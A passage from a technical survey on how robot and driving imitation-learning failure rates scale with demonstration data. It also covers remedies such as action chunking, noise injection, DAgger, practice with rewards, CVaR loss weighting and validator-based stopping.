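*SuperSuit* (2026), which presents a new interface for recording demonstrations, includes a simple learning curve for a physical robot that stacks crates, trained on demonstrations that people recorded by remote control. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) gives a similar curve for a robot hand that inserts a parcel. Every policy in that study faced identical random test conditions, which suggests that the tests ran in a simulator. The table uses two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, so 100 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 3.6% on the failure rate, instead of the one-sided 3.0%.

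| Task | Demonstrations | Failed runs | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking crates | 60 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 56–94% |
| Stacking crates | 110 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| Stacking crates | 210 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |
| Stacking crates | 410 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 9–49% |
| Inserting a parcel | 50 | 73 of 100 | 73% | 63–81% |
| Inserting a parcel | 100 | 56 of 100 | 56% | 46–66% |
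| Inserting a parcel | 297 | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0–3.6% |

The crate-stacking failure rate falls roughly as n^(−0.6). Test noise alone gives this exponent a typical error of about 0.2, so 1/√n fits well and 1/n remains possible. The 410 demonstrations took about 31 hours to record. If this trend continued, reaching a 1% failure rate would take roughly 200 times as many demonstrations, or more than 6,000 hours of recording.

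No single power law fits the parcel results. Doubling the data from 50 to 100 demonstrations removed less than a quarter of the failures, while tripling that to 300 left none in 100 runs. This uneven drop could be due to a threshold in the task or luck in training.

The most systematic measurements come from a simulator. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 policies on three tasks, varying the number of demonstrations, n, and the tolerance, such as the gap between a peg and its hole. At each tolerance, they fitted a power law to the failure rate as n increased. The table shows some of their exponents and how much more data each one implies for halving the failure rate. If the failure rate fell as 1/n, halving it would take twice as much data.

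| Task | Tolerance | Exponent | Data for half the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a hole | 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| Peg in a hole | 6 mm | 0.49 | 4 times |
| Peg in a hole | 4 mm | 0.19 | about 40 times |
| Rolling a ball to a target | 200 mm | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Stacking narrow blocks | 10 mm | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Stacking narrow blocks | 4 mm | 0.06 | over 10,000 times |

Every exponent is below 1, and the curve becomes flatter as the tolerance shrinks. Xu and colleagues also fitted the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate:

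log N = m/(P − c) + k,

where N is the number of demonstrations, P is the tolerance, c is the finest tolerance the whole system can reach, and m and k are constants. The two sets of fits agree if the logarithms are to base 2. On that reading, a 10% failure rate on the peg task takes about 2,300 demonstrations with a 10 mm gap, 12,000 with 7 mm and 300,000 with 5 mm. The last two figures are extrapolations, since the datasets contained a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

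The failure rates in these fits are fairly high. Even with a 10 mm gap, the fitted line gives about 14% at 2,000 demonstrations and would reach 1% only at about 80,000. Each point also comes from a single training run, scored by the average of its three best checkpoints, so the failure rates look lower than an engineer should expect from a checkpoint chosen in advance.

### More rooms and objects

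Imitators often have to work in places where nobody recorded a demonstration. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of varying the rooms and objects from that of adding demonstrations. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran physical robots more than 15,000 times. Their two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms, with a different object in each room, and then trained policies on subsets of the rooms and of the demonstrations.

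Testers scored each step of a run from 0 to 3 points. In new rooms with new objects, the gap between the average score and a perfect one fell roughly as a power law in the number of training rooms. More rooms helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. More demonstrations per room helped only up to about 50, with performance levelling off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 rooms, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In a separate experiment with 16 rooms and 64 objects, going from 800 demonstrations to 6,400 made little difference.

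The missing-mass argument predicts this if n counts rooms instead of demonstrations. In a brief review of later work on robot scaling laws, *Teach and Grow* (2026) likewise describes diversity as often more valuable than repeated samples of the same condition.

Lin and colleagues then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms for two more tasks. The next table shows the results for all four tasks, each tested in 40 runs across eight new rooms.

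| Task | Failed runs | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 6 of 40 | 15% | 6–30% |
| Placing a mouse | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 2–20% |
| Folding a towel | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 4–27% |
| Unplugging a charger | 4 of 40 | 10% | 3–24% |

The intervals treat the 40 runs as independent. Success varied considerably between rooms, so the real uncertainty about an average new room is larger.

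For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues extrapolate that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 rooms, each with its own object, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per room. The gap to a perfect score would shrink from about 0.07 with 32 rooms to 0.01 with 1,191, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.5, the same as in the earlier power-law model of rare situations with a = 2. The match may be a coincidence, because the fit uses only six points. Six points were also too few to estimate an error floor, so Lin and colleagues left one out. A floor of two or three percentage points would hardly show in their data but would make a score of 0.99 impossible.

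The score gap also doesn't measure how often a policy fails. The pouring policy had a gap of 0.08 but failed in 15% of runs, while the charger policy had a gap of 0.11 and failed in 10%.

Changing a task can remove much of the improvement gained from demonstrations. *RoboWits* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on 200 real demonstrations for each of three tasks, then tested it on the original tasks and on five to seven altered versions of each. Success dropped sharply on the altered versions, with 50 runs of each original task and 20 of each altered version. On four harder tasks, the model failed in at least 74% of runs of the original version after 200 demonstrations, and it did far worse on the altered versions.

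Varied data from other tasks can help. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from hundreds of tasks, then fine-tuned them on one task at a time. It compared them with policies trained only on that task, using 50 real runs or about 200 simulated ones per task and policy. Testers on the real robots did not know which policy they were running.

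On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the pretrained policies were clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the researchers changed them. In a real-world task, setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the task's demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. The single-task policy never completed the task, so its failure rate was probably at least 94%.

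These comparisons don't show how failure rates fall as they approach zero, because the researchers chose tasks with a success rate of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. When they varied the amount of pretraining data, success on the five test tasks was so low that they had to compare partial credit instead of success rates.

### Plateaus with other causes

Some failure rates stay flat for reasons that have little to do with the number of demonstrations. In the parcel study, more data gave no clear improvement when the robot had to work at twice the normal speed. The expert failed in 16% of runs at that speed, compared with none of 100 at normal speed, so we would not expect plain cloning to fail much less often than that.

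Ambiguous demonstrations can cause a plateau even when the expert is excellent. Xu and colleagues' first scripted expert paused at the hole to realign the peg twice, and succeeded in about 98% of attempts with a 5 mm gap. The stages of this realignment were hard for the imitator to distinguish in the camera images. A second expert pushed the peg straight in and succeeded about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successful attempts. Imitating those attempts instead improved the finest achievable tolerance from 2.35 mm to 1.27 mm.

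Missing information has a similar effect. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, the limit in Xu and colleagues' experiments rose from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. Lin and colleagues found that their pouring policy confused the moment before pouring with the moment after. Adding an image from a quarter of a second earlier improved the policy significantly without any new demonstrations.

The network can also limit improvement. On the ball-rolling task, Xu and colleagues' first network improved so irregularly with data that a power law explained only 22% of the variation. With a larger network, a power law explained 99%. In the Toyota study, one fine-tuned policy for turning over a cup failed in 133 of 200 simulated runs. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of those failures, so a single fault caused two thirds of them.

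The evidence that inconsistency between people causes these plateaus is less direct. Lin and colleagues recommend that data collectors standardise their movements and timing, but they present this as practical advice, not as a finding.

### Driving in ordinary and difficult scenarios

Driving studies can use far more data and test runs than studies on real robots, because companies record human driving continuously and test policies in simulation. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained policies at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second segments. A test run failed if the simulated car hit something or left the road.

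A separate network ranked the segments by difficulty by predicting whether an existing driving program would have a collision or near miss. The next table compares plain cloning with cloning combined with reinforcement learning, which penalises getting too close to other vehicles or the road edge. The failure rates are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points.

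| Test segments | Number | Cloning, all data | Cloning, hardest 10% of data | Combination, hardest 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 4.35% | 3.64% | 2.81% |
| Hardest 50% | 66,000 | 5.14% | 2.71% | 1.76% |
| Hardest 10% | 19,000 | 6.72% | 3.45% | 2.01% |
| Hardest 1% | 1,200 | 9.74% | 5.79% | 2.59% |

The policy cloned from all the data failed about 2.2 times as often on the hardest 1% of segments as on average. That 1% accounted for only about 2% of all failures, and the hardest 10% for about 15%, so most failures occurred in segments ranked as fairly ordinary. This seems to conflict with the idea that a few rare situations cause most of the remaining failures, but the ranking was based on another driving program, whose weaknesses may differ from the imitator's.

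The choice of training data mattered more than its quantity. The hardest 10% contained 400,000 segments, one sixteenth of the full dataset, yet training on it reduced failures by 41% on the hardest test segments and by 16% overall. Training only on the hardest 1%, or 40,000 segments, instead raised the overall failure rate to 6.85%. If the test sets are comparable, the figures imply that even training on the hardest 10% raised cloning's failure rate on the easier half of segments from about 3.6% to 4.6%.

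Adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by another 55% on the hardest segments and 23% overall. Some of this gain may come from more cautious driving, since the combined policy covered 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 98% for cloning alone.

The simulation also causes some failures. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so they sometimes hit the policy's car when it had slowed down or changed position. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy in difficult segments and attributed 15 to this effect. If that share is typical, about one percentage point of the 2.59% failure rate comes from the simulation, and better driving data cannot remove it.

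A failure rate of 4.35% per ten-second segment means one failure about every four minutes, or roughly every two miles at 30 miles per hour. Complete driverless cars, which have many safeguards besides a learned policy, do far better. Liu and Feng cite a rate of about one disengagement per 50,000 miles in California's 2021 report, where a disengagement means that the automated system gives up control.

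### Larger driving datasets

Later work shows that more driving data can stop helping quite early. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) cloned human driving from nine-second scenes without traffic lights in a public Waymo dataset. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning in the simulator, on up to 10,000 scenes. The next table gives failure rates in new scenes, averaged over three training runs.

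| Training scenes | Cloning: collisions | Cloning: off the road | Reinforcement learning: collisions | Reinforcement learning: off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% | – | – |

The first tenfold increase in data reduced cloning's collisions by about a third, and the next eightfold increase made no measurable difference. At 80,000 scenes, the collision rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between training runs, which could hide a small improvement. If collisions had kept falling at the earlier rate, they would have reached about 5%.

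Jeon and colleagues suggest one reason for the plateau. They tested how well the movements of nearby cars could be predicted from the network's internal activity. These predictions stopped improving at about 10,000 scenes, and before near collisions they often identified the dangerous car too late. Most of the recorded driving is simple and straight, so extra scenes may add few near collisions.

A network of fixed size might also stop improving because it is too small. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, increased network size and data together at Waymo, using 447,000 hours of human driving. They trained 84 networks to predict the movements of several road users at once, and found that, on a logarithmic scale, the best network size grows about 1.5 times as fast as the best dataset size. Ten times as much data therefore calls for a network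 about 27 times as large and nearly 200 times as much computation.

They then fine-tuned the networks to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. The number of failed scenarios fell as a power law in computing power, plus a constant that more computing would not remove. The scenarios were chosen to be interesting and varied, so the curve is little help in comparing ordinary driving with very difficult driving.

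Their definition of failure may explain part of the constant. A run failed if the car collided or got much further or much less far than the human driver had. Two careful drivers might make different choices at the same junction, one waiting and the other going, so a perfectly safe policy could still fail some scenarios, however much data it had learned from.

### Reliability figures from robot developers

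The lowest published failure rates come from companies reporting on their own robots. In April 2026, Generalist announced that its GEN-1 model succeeded in more than 99% of attempts on several tasks, though some complex tasks did not reach 99% (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After pretraining on a very large dataset, the model needed about an hour of robot data for each task. According to The Robot Report, the average failure rate was 81% for models trained from scratch, 36% for the company's previous model, GEN-0, and 1% for GEN-1. Generalist changed both its data and its algorithms between GEN-0 and GEN-1, so these figures do not show how failure rates fall with data alone.

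The company also published runs of consecutive successes. For each run, the next table gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate and the chance that a policy with a 1% failure rate would complete the run.

| Task | Successes in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | practically 0 |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
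| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% | 42% |

These limits are valid only if the company fixed the length of each run in advance and reported the first attempt. If it chose the best of several runs, the true failure rates could be higher. Even then, the block-packing result is strong evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 100 for those blocks in that workspace, because a policy that fails once in 100 attempts would almost never succeed 1,800 times in a row.

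Figures from workplaces are harder to convert into failure rates. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) repeats figures from Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, for a laundry robot that worked without human help 92% of the time. The other 8%, nearly five minutes per hour, could be about ten interventions of 30 seconds each or about one of five minutes.

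The same report describes a warehouse robot that packs 165 items per hour with minimal intervention. At that speed, a 1% failure rate would mean a failure about every 36 minutes. On Physical Intelligence's website, a customer reports better success rates with each new model, but still has a team that intervenes remotely.

MindStudio, a software company, describes a 13-hour continuous test of a Physical Intelligence policy. Even if nobody had to intervene, and assuming interventions occur at a constant rate, the test would show with 95% confidence only that they are needed less than about once every four hours.

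### Measuring a slope near 1%

Lu and colleagues had enough test runs to measure failure rates near 1%. Their combined policy failed about 1,160 times on 66,000 segments, a rate of 1.76%. But their training sets differed in difficulty as well as size, so we can't use the results to estimate how fast failure rates fall with more data. Two other studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Jeon and colleagues, varied the amount of data more systematically, but their policies failed much more often. Generalist reports failure rates of 1% or less, but doesn't show how they change with the number of demonstrations.

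On physical robots, mistakes in recording results can also hide improvements. The Toyota Research Institute had a second group of people check about a quarter of its nearly 2,700 real runs, and they disagreed with the original success label in 2.31% of cases. If testers mislabel both successes and failures at this rate, a policy that truly fails in 1% of runs would appear to fail in about 3.3%, and one that fails in 0.1% would appear to fail in 2.4%. A tenfold reduction in failures would look like a reduction of about a quarter, however many runs the test included. Reviewing a video of every recorded failure would remove most of this error, because nearly all the mislabelled runs would be successes recorded as failures.

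## What lowers the failure rate faster than more of the same demonstrations?

Several remedies can lower the failure rate faster than more of the same demonstrations, but each addresses a particular cause of failure. Disturbing the expert during recording is a low-effort way to stop small errors from growing, and practice with rewards roughly halved the failure rate of one set of physical robots. Most experiments measured average reward or tested policies that still failed often, so they provide little evidence about failures that occur only once in a hundred runs.

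### Executing several actions at a time

Action chunking needs no new data. The policy executes ℓ predicted actions before it observes the state again. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if ℓ is large enough,

trajectory error ≤ constant × on-expert error,

where the constant does not depend on the horizon H. If more demonstrations reduce the on-expert error as n^(−α), the trajectory error falls at the same rate. Ordinary cloning has no such guarantee, because its errors can grow exponentially even in a stable environment.

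The theorem assumes that the environment is open-loop stable, meaning that the effect of an error fades while the robot carries out actions fixed in advance. It also assumes that the predicted actions would stabilise some model of the environment, though the model may be wrong.

A short calculation shows why chunks help. Suppose two runs of the same imitator begin a chunk a distance x apart. The environment shrinks this gap by a factor ρ at each step. The two chunks contain slightly different actions, because the policy observed different states, but those differences fade at the same rate. With the stability constant C and the policy's slope L both set to 1, the gap at the end of the chunk is at most

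(ρ^ℓ + ℓρ^(ℓ−1)) × x.

For ρ = 0.5, this factor is 1.5 with single actions, 0.88 with chunks of three and 0.07 with chunks of eight. A policy that reacts at every step could therefore widen the gap by half at each step, while one that uses eight-step chunks must shrink it about fifteenfold per chunk. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of C and L, so short chunks are often enough.

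Zhang and colleagues tested this on an artificial stable system with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each. Although all their networks had a training error of 10^(−6) or less, errors still grew exponentially with the network that reacted at every step. Chunking reduced this growth.

They also tested the effects of predicting and executing a chunk separately. On the simulated tool-hanging task, they trained networks to predict between 4 and 64 actions and varied how many of these the robot executed. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. Very long chunks reduced success again. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 leaves the robot without feedback for about a second and a half.

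Chunking fails when the environment is unstable without feedback. In the earlier example, a walker's tilt grows by 15% per step unless something corrects it. An error in the first action of a chunk then grows 2.7-fold by step 8, 8-fold by step 16 and 76-fold by step 32. With feedback, the expert would have shrunk the error by 5% per step. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, where the policy sets torques directly and no low-level controller holds the body in position. Chunking suits robot arms that move to target positions much better than it suits walkers.

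### Disturbing the expert during recording

Noise injection works even if the environment is unstable without feedback. At each step the expert chooses an action a, but the robot executes

a + σz,

where z is a random vector of length at most 1 and σ sets the size of the disturbance. The dataset stores the undisturbed action a. The disturbance pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next actions show how to get back.

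Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing equal numbers of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations. Their guarantee is

trajectory error ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × on-expert error,

where the on-expert error is now an average over the mixture. The bound grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially. It requires the expert to make the closed loop stable, and the environment and both policies to be smooth. Smoothness also limits σ, but within that limit more noise is better, and doubling σ reduces the bound by a factor of four.

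A more detailed version of the bound bears directly on rare failures. It has one term proportional to the on-expert error without noise, which does not depend on H, and a second term,

H × Σ P(squared action error at step t exceeds cσ²),

where c is a constant and the sum runs over all steps. Only large errors on the mixed demonstrations contribute to this term. If the distribution of errors does not have too heavy a tail, the term is of order H/σ⁴ times the square of the on-expert error, so reducing that error tenfold reduces the term a hundredfold. Once the imitator is accurate enough, the horizon hardly matters.

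Random noise in every direction enters through the same motors as the imitator's errors, so it spreads the expert's states most in the directions where action errors have the largest effect. For small disturbances, the covariance of the states around the expert's path is approximately σ²W, where the matrix W, the controllability Gramian, adds up the effects of all earlier disturbances. The demonstrations include few examples in directions that barely respond to the motors, but the imitator's errors also grow very little in those directions.

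The undisturbed half of the data is necessary too. Suppose the next state is x + u and the expert always chooses u = −x, so it reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, it lands at a random point roughly σ away from zero, and in many dimensions almost never much closer. An imitator could therefore match every disturbed recording and still act wrongly at zero, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time. The resulting trajectory error can be of order σ⁴ however well the imitator fits the disturbed data, but one undisturbed demonstration would reveal the mistake.

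Storing the disturbed action instead of the intended one can ruin the data. On HalfCheetah with σ = 1, which changes each torque by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, imitators trained on the disturbed actions failed badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved.

### Noise injection on HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues compared noise injection with DAgger, the query method described earlier, and with DART, which also disturbs the expert but shapes the noise to resemble the current imitator's errors. DAgger and DART need repeated rounds of data collection and training, five in this experiment, whereas noise injection collects all its data at once. For each setting, they trained five imitators and tested them in 100 runs of 300 steps.

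The HalfCheetah experiments used values of σ up to 1. With enough noise, the imitators earned far more reward than plain cloning and about as much as DAgger and DART. The proportion of undisturbed demonstrations made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

On Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues used values of σ from 0.05 to 0.25. Noise injection reliably improved the reward, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse, which they attribute to poor early runs by DAgger's imitators and overly aggressive noise in DART. They chose the upper limit of σ so that the disturbed expert still completed about 80% of the possible steps, which means it fell fairly often. A physical humanoid might not survive these falls, so engineers would need smaller disturbances, a safety harness or a simulator.

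These experiments measured reward, so they don't show how often the best imitators fell. They are good evidence that noise injection prevents large compounding errors, but only indirect evidence that it removes the last few falls.

Noise injection also works with action chunking, provided the chunks are not too long. Injecting noise during half of the 50 demonstrations improved performance on the tool-hanging task. With long chunks, the network has to predict the expert's responses to disturbances that have not happened yet, so the useful corrections appear random in the training data.

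### Asking the expert about the imitator's own states

Noise injection produces mistakes like those an imitator might make. DAgger uses the ones it does make:

1. Train an imitator on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run it and record the states it reaches. The expert may share control in early rounds.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain, and return to step 2.

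How much this should help depends on recoverability, μ, the most expected future reward that a single wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. Foster and colleagues give DAgger's regret bound for a deterministic expert as order

μH × log(|Π|) / n,

where n is now the number of rounds. If the walker earns one point per step and can always regain its balance after one bad action, μ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to H. Cloning's whole-trajectory bound grows no faster if one policy covers all steps, which removes the main theoretical argument for DAgger.

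For falls, the comparison is less favourable to DAgger. If the only reward is one point for a run without a fall, μ is the most that one wrong action can raise the chance of falling. Cloning's bound is then of order log(|Π|)/n, so over 1,000 steps DAgger's bound is lower only if μ is below about 0.001. μ is 1 if there is even one delicate state where a single bad step makes a fall certain. The argument for DAgger is stronger with continuous torques, because cloning's bound no longer applies.

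Foster and colleagues construct problems where querying the expert helps enormously, though no method of querying can beat cloning on every problem. In one two-step task, the expert's first action is random and follows a very complicated rule, while its second action follows a simple rule that repairs any mistake in the first. An algorithm that learns only from recordings has to learn the complicated rule, and it needs more demonstrations the more complex that rule is. DAgger, which queries the expert, learns the repair within a few runs. Similarly, a robot hand might not need to copy every detail of how a person approaches a cup if it can learn to adjust its grip afterwards.

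In a second construction, the learner receives the value of each possible action as well as the expert's choice. The AggreVaTe algorithm, which uses these values in the states it reaches, succeeds within a few runs. DAgger without the values needs far more data, and so does any algorithm that has the values only for recorded expert states. In the earlier three-state example, even DAgger doesn't help, and the learner has to visit an informative state deliberately.

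Querying the expert can also help when the imitator's network is too small to represent the expert's policy. The expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and a network that predicts only how good each action is can ignore those choices. OVI, an algorithm by Viano and colleagues, learns these values while querying the expert in the states its own policy reaches. They gave OVI and DAgger ten rounds of queries and cloning ten demonstrations, with an expert network 64 units wide. OVI got more reward than both when the learner's network was smaller than the expert's, and its advantage was largest for the smallest networks. Its guarantee is much weaker for rare failures, because the number of queries grows as 1/ε⁴ for a regret of ε, so reducing regret tenfold would take 10,000 times as many queries.

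Noisy experts are another case where queries pay. When the expert slips during a recording, the slip changes all the states that follow. When it slips while answering a query, it spoils one answer, because the imitator's actions determine the next state. If a deterministic expert slips with probability η and no single wrong action is more likely than ρ when it does, Sriraman and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed is proportional to

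1 / (1 − η(1 + ρ))²,

as long as η is not too large. With slips in 20% of answers and ρ = 0.1, this is only about 1.6 times the number for a perfect expert.

DAgger becomes less efficient as failures become rare. If an imitator falls in 0.1% of runs, a round of 100 runs contains no fall about 90% of the time. With 1,000 steps per run, the expert would still have to label 100,000 states, nearly all of them ordinary. Starting the runs from conditions with a high predicted risk of failure would use the expert's time better. People may also find it hard to say what they would do in a state they did not steer into. On robot arms, corrections had only a slight effect in the furniture task but a large one in *RaC*.

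### Practising with rewards after cloning

Reinforcement learning lets the imitator practise and changes its policy according to how well each run went. If the imitator fails 1% of the time, 1,000 practice runs contain about ten failures, whereas 1,000 more expert demonstrations may not contain any of the states that led to them. Because reinforcement learning learns from rewards, it can also reduce the failure rate below the expert's, which plain cloning is not expected to do.

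Practice has a weakness that cloning doesn't share, which is that the policy has to try the right action before it can learn that it works. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, express this as a condition on the cloned policy π:

π(action | state) ≥ γ × demonstrator's probability of that action,

for every state and action. With γ = 0.01, the policy may need 100 times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a particular action.

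Plain cloning can fail this condition completely. In a problem with few states and actions, the cloned policy gives zero probability, in any state the demonstrations cover, to every action not shown there. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks where, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, at least half of all datasets omit actions the policy needs to come within ε of the demonstrator's return. More practice can't fix this, because the policy never tries the missing actions.

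Adding a few random actions in every state solves the problem, but they also occur where the policy already chooses the right action, so they must be rare to keep the regret low. As the number of demonstrations grows and the regret falls, the share of random actions must shrink too, and finding a missing action takes longer.

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness only where the demonstrations leave doubt. With A possible actions, they start from

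probability = (times the demonstrator took this action here + 1) / (visits to this state + A).

Suppose there are two actions and the demonstrator took the first on all three visits to a state. Plain cloning gives the second action zero probability, while this formula gives it 20%. After 998 such visits, that probability falls to 0.1%. The final policy mixes a small share of this distribution into the cloned policy. It keeps cloning's regret guarantee, and for actions that the demonstrator rarely takes, γ is of order 1/(A + H), up to logarithmic factors.

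A robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so the practical version estimates doubt by training many simple networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measuring how much their predictions differ in each state. It then adds noise of that size to the recorded actions while training the final policy. Unlike noise injection, this changes only the training data, so the expert never has to recover from a disturbance.

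The next table gives failure rates before and after practice. The simulated tasks used 2,000 practice runs and the real ones used 100. After practice, a second network scored several actions proposed by the policy, and the robot took the highest-scoring one.

| Task | Plain cloning: before | After | Posterior cloning: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks | 78% | 64% | 77% | 37% |
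| Putting corn in a pot, real robot | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Picking up a banana, real robot | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The real-world policies had learned from only ten demonstrations. Each test had only twenty runs, but the simulated results point the same way. In a simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from more varied practice or from a wider choice of actions afterwards. The wider choice of actions explained the gain, since using the posterior policy only after practice raised success from 68% to 83%, while using it only during practice lowered success to 29%.

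All of these policies still failed often. An imitator that already succeeds in 99% of runs is uncertain in few states, so the added noise would matter mainly in rarely recorded situations. It should help most with rare failures there, but nobody appears to have measured this.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, reports a result closer to practical use, on robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own runs and expert interventions. One network learns how well runs usually turn out from each state. The policy then learns to distinguish actions that led to better results than expected from those that led to worse.

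Adding data from the robots' own experience roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and on varied laundry, and more than doubled successes per hour. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of espresso runs, so its failure rate probably fell from below 20% to below 10%. In one experiment, each round of practice used 300 runs on four robots.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* does not report a comparison between practice and an equal amount of extra demonstrations, so we can't tell from its results how much faster practice lowers the failure rate. Practice also needs a reliable way to judge success and a robot that can fail safely. Improvement slows as failures become rare, because at a failure rate of 0.1%, about 74% of rounds of 300 runs would contain no failures.

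### Recording and weighting difficult cases

The fastest way to teach an imitator to handle a known rare situation is to create that situation and record demonstrations in it. If the floor is icy in one run in 1,000, five demonstrations on a deliberately iced floor can replace the roughly 9,200 ordinary ones calculated earlier. This only works for hazards that someone has anticipated.

*RePO-VLA* (2026) applies this approach to robot arms. Its data collectors deliberately cause slips and displace objects, then record the corrections. The paper compares the result with RECAP's learning method, using the same base model and equal amounts of recovery data. The data for RECAP came from the robot's ordinary runs, so it contained fewer severe failures. The paper treats the two approaches as complementary and does not conclude that either is better. Targeted data can also displace too much ordinary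 data. In the Waymo study, training only on the hardest 1% of segments raised the overall failure rate.

If the difficult cases are already in the data, the training loss can give them more weight. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, did this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. In their version, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10% of examples. At each update, the algorithm computes the loss of every example in a batch and learns only from the 10% with the highest losses.

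In one experiment, a network learned to imitate a programmed driver in a racing simulator with parked cars on the road. After training on the average loss, it had 0.83 collisions per 100 miles. After one further pass through the data with the CVaR loss, it drove the same distance without a collision, although its errors on easy examples rose moderately.

The result is promising but weak, because the test covered only about 480 miles, with four collisions for the comparison policy and none for the new loss. Two equally safe policies would produce a result this one-sided in favour of the new loss about 6% of the time. Even 480 miles without a collision are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6 per 100 miles.

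This loss can also help only to a limited extent, because keeping the worst 10% of examples raises the weight of any one example at most tenfold. In the earlier case of 20 ice steps among a million, ice would still make up no more than 0.02% of the examples used. A stricter cut-off would raise that share, but it would also give more weight to recording errors, which tend to have high losses too. Reweighting also can't add states that the expert never visited.

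### Stopping or handing over

A policy can also avoid failures by stopping. The method of Goel and colleagues, mentioned earlier, stops the imitator when one of a few comparison policies, called validators, disagrees with it. To choose the validators, the algorithm needs recordings of the expert's states in the new environment, but not its actions. For example, a driving company could use dashcam videos from another city, which don't include the steering commands.

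A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose that the expert and K validators are all drawn at random from the policies that match the recordings. Each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the imitator, so the probability that the expert disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). This bound is 10% with nine validators and 1% with 99. But each extra validator may also disagree when the imitator is right, causing a needless stop.

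The next table illustrates this trade for a policy that would fail in 100 of 10,000 runs. The detection and false-alarm rates are invented.

| Stopping rule | Failures left | Failures avoided | Good runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient: catches 50%, stops 0.5% of good runs | 50 | 50 | about 50 |
| Moderate: catches 90%, stops 5% | 10 | 90 | 495 |
| Strict: catches 99%, stops 20% | 1 | 99 | 1,980 |

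Moving from the moderate rule to the strict one prevents nine more failures and leaves 1,485 more tasks undone. This may be worthwhile for a car that can pull over safely, but probably not for a robot that folds shirts.

For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that the rate of needless stops in the training environment and the regret before stopping can both be of order √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. Reducing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data. This rate is slower than cloning's 1/n, but the guarantee holds for any change in how the environment responds to actions, whereas cloning's holds only if the environment stays the same.

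Counting only what happens before the imitator stops can be misleading, because a walker that stops in mid-stride and then falls would have no regret by that measure. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version where the expert takes over and finishes the run, so that handing over too late counts against the imitator. This version suits a car with an attentive driver better than one whose driver has stopped watching the road, because in practice the value of a handover depends on how quickly the person can respond. The support for these methods is mainly theoretical.

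### Which remedy suits which cause

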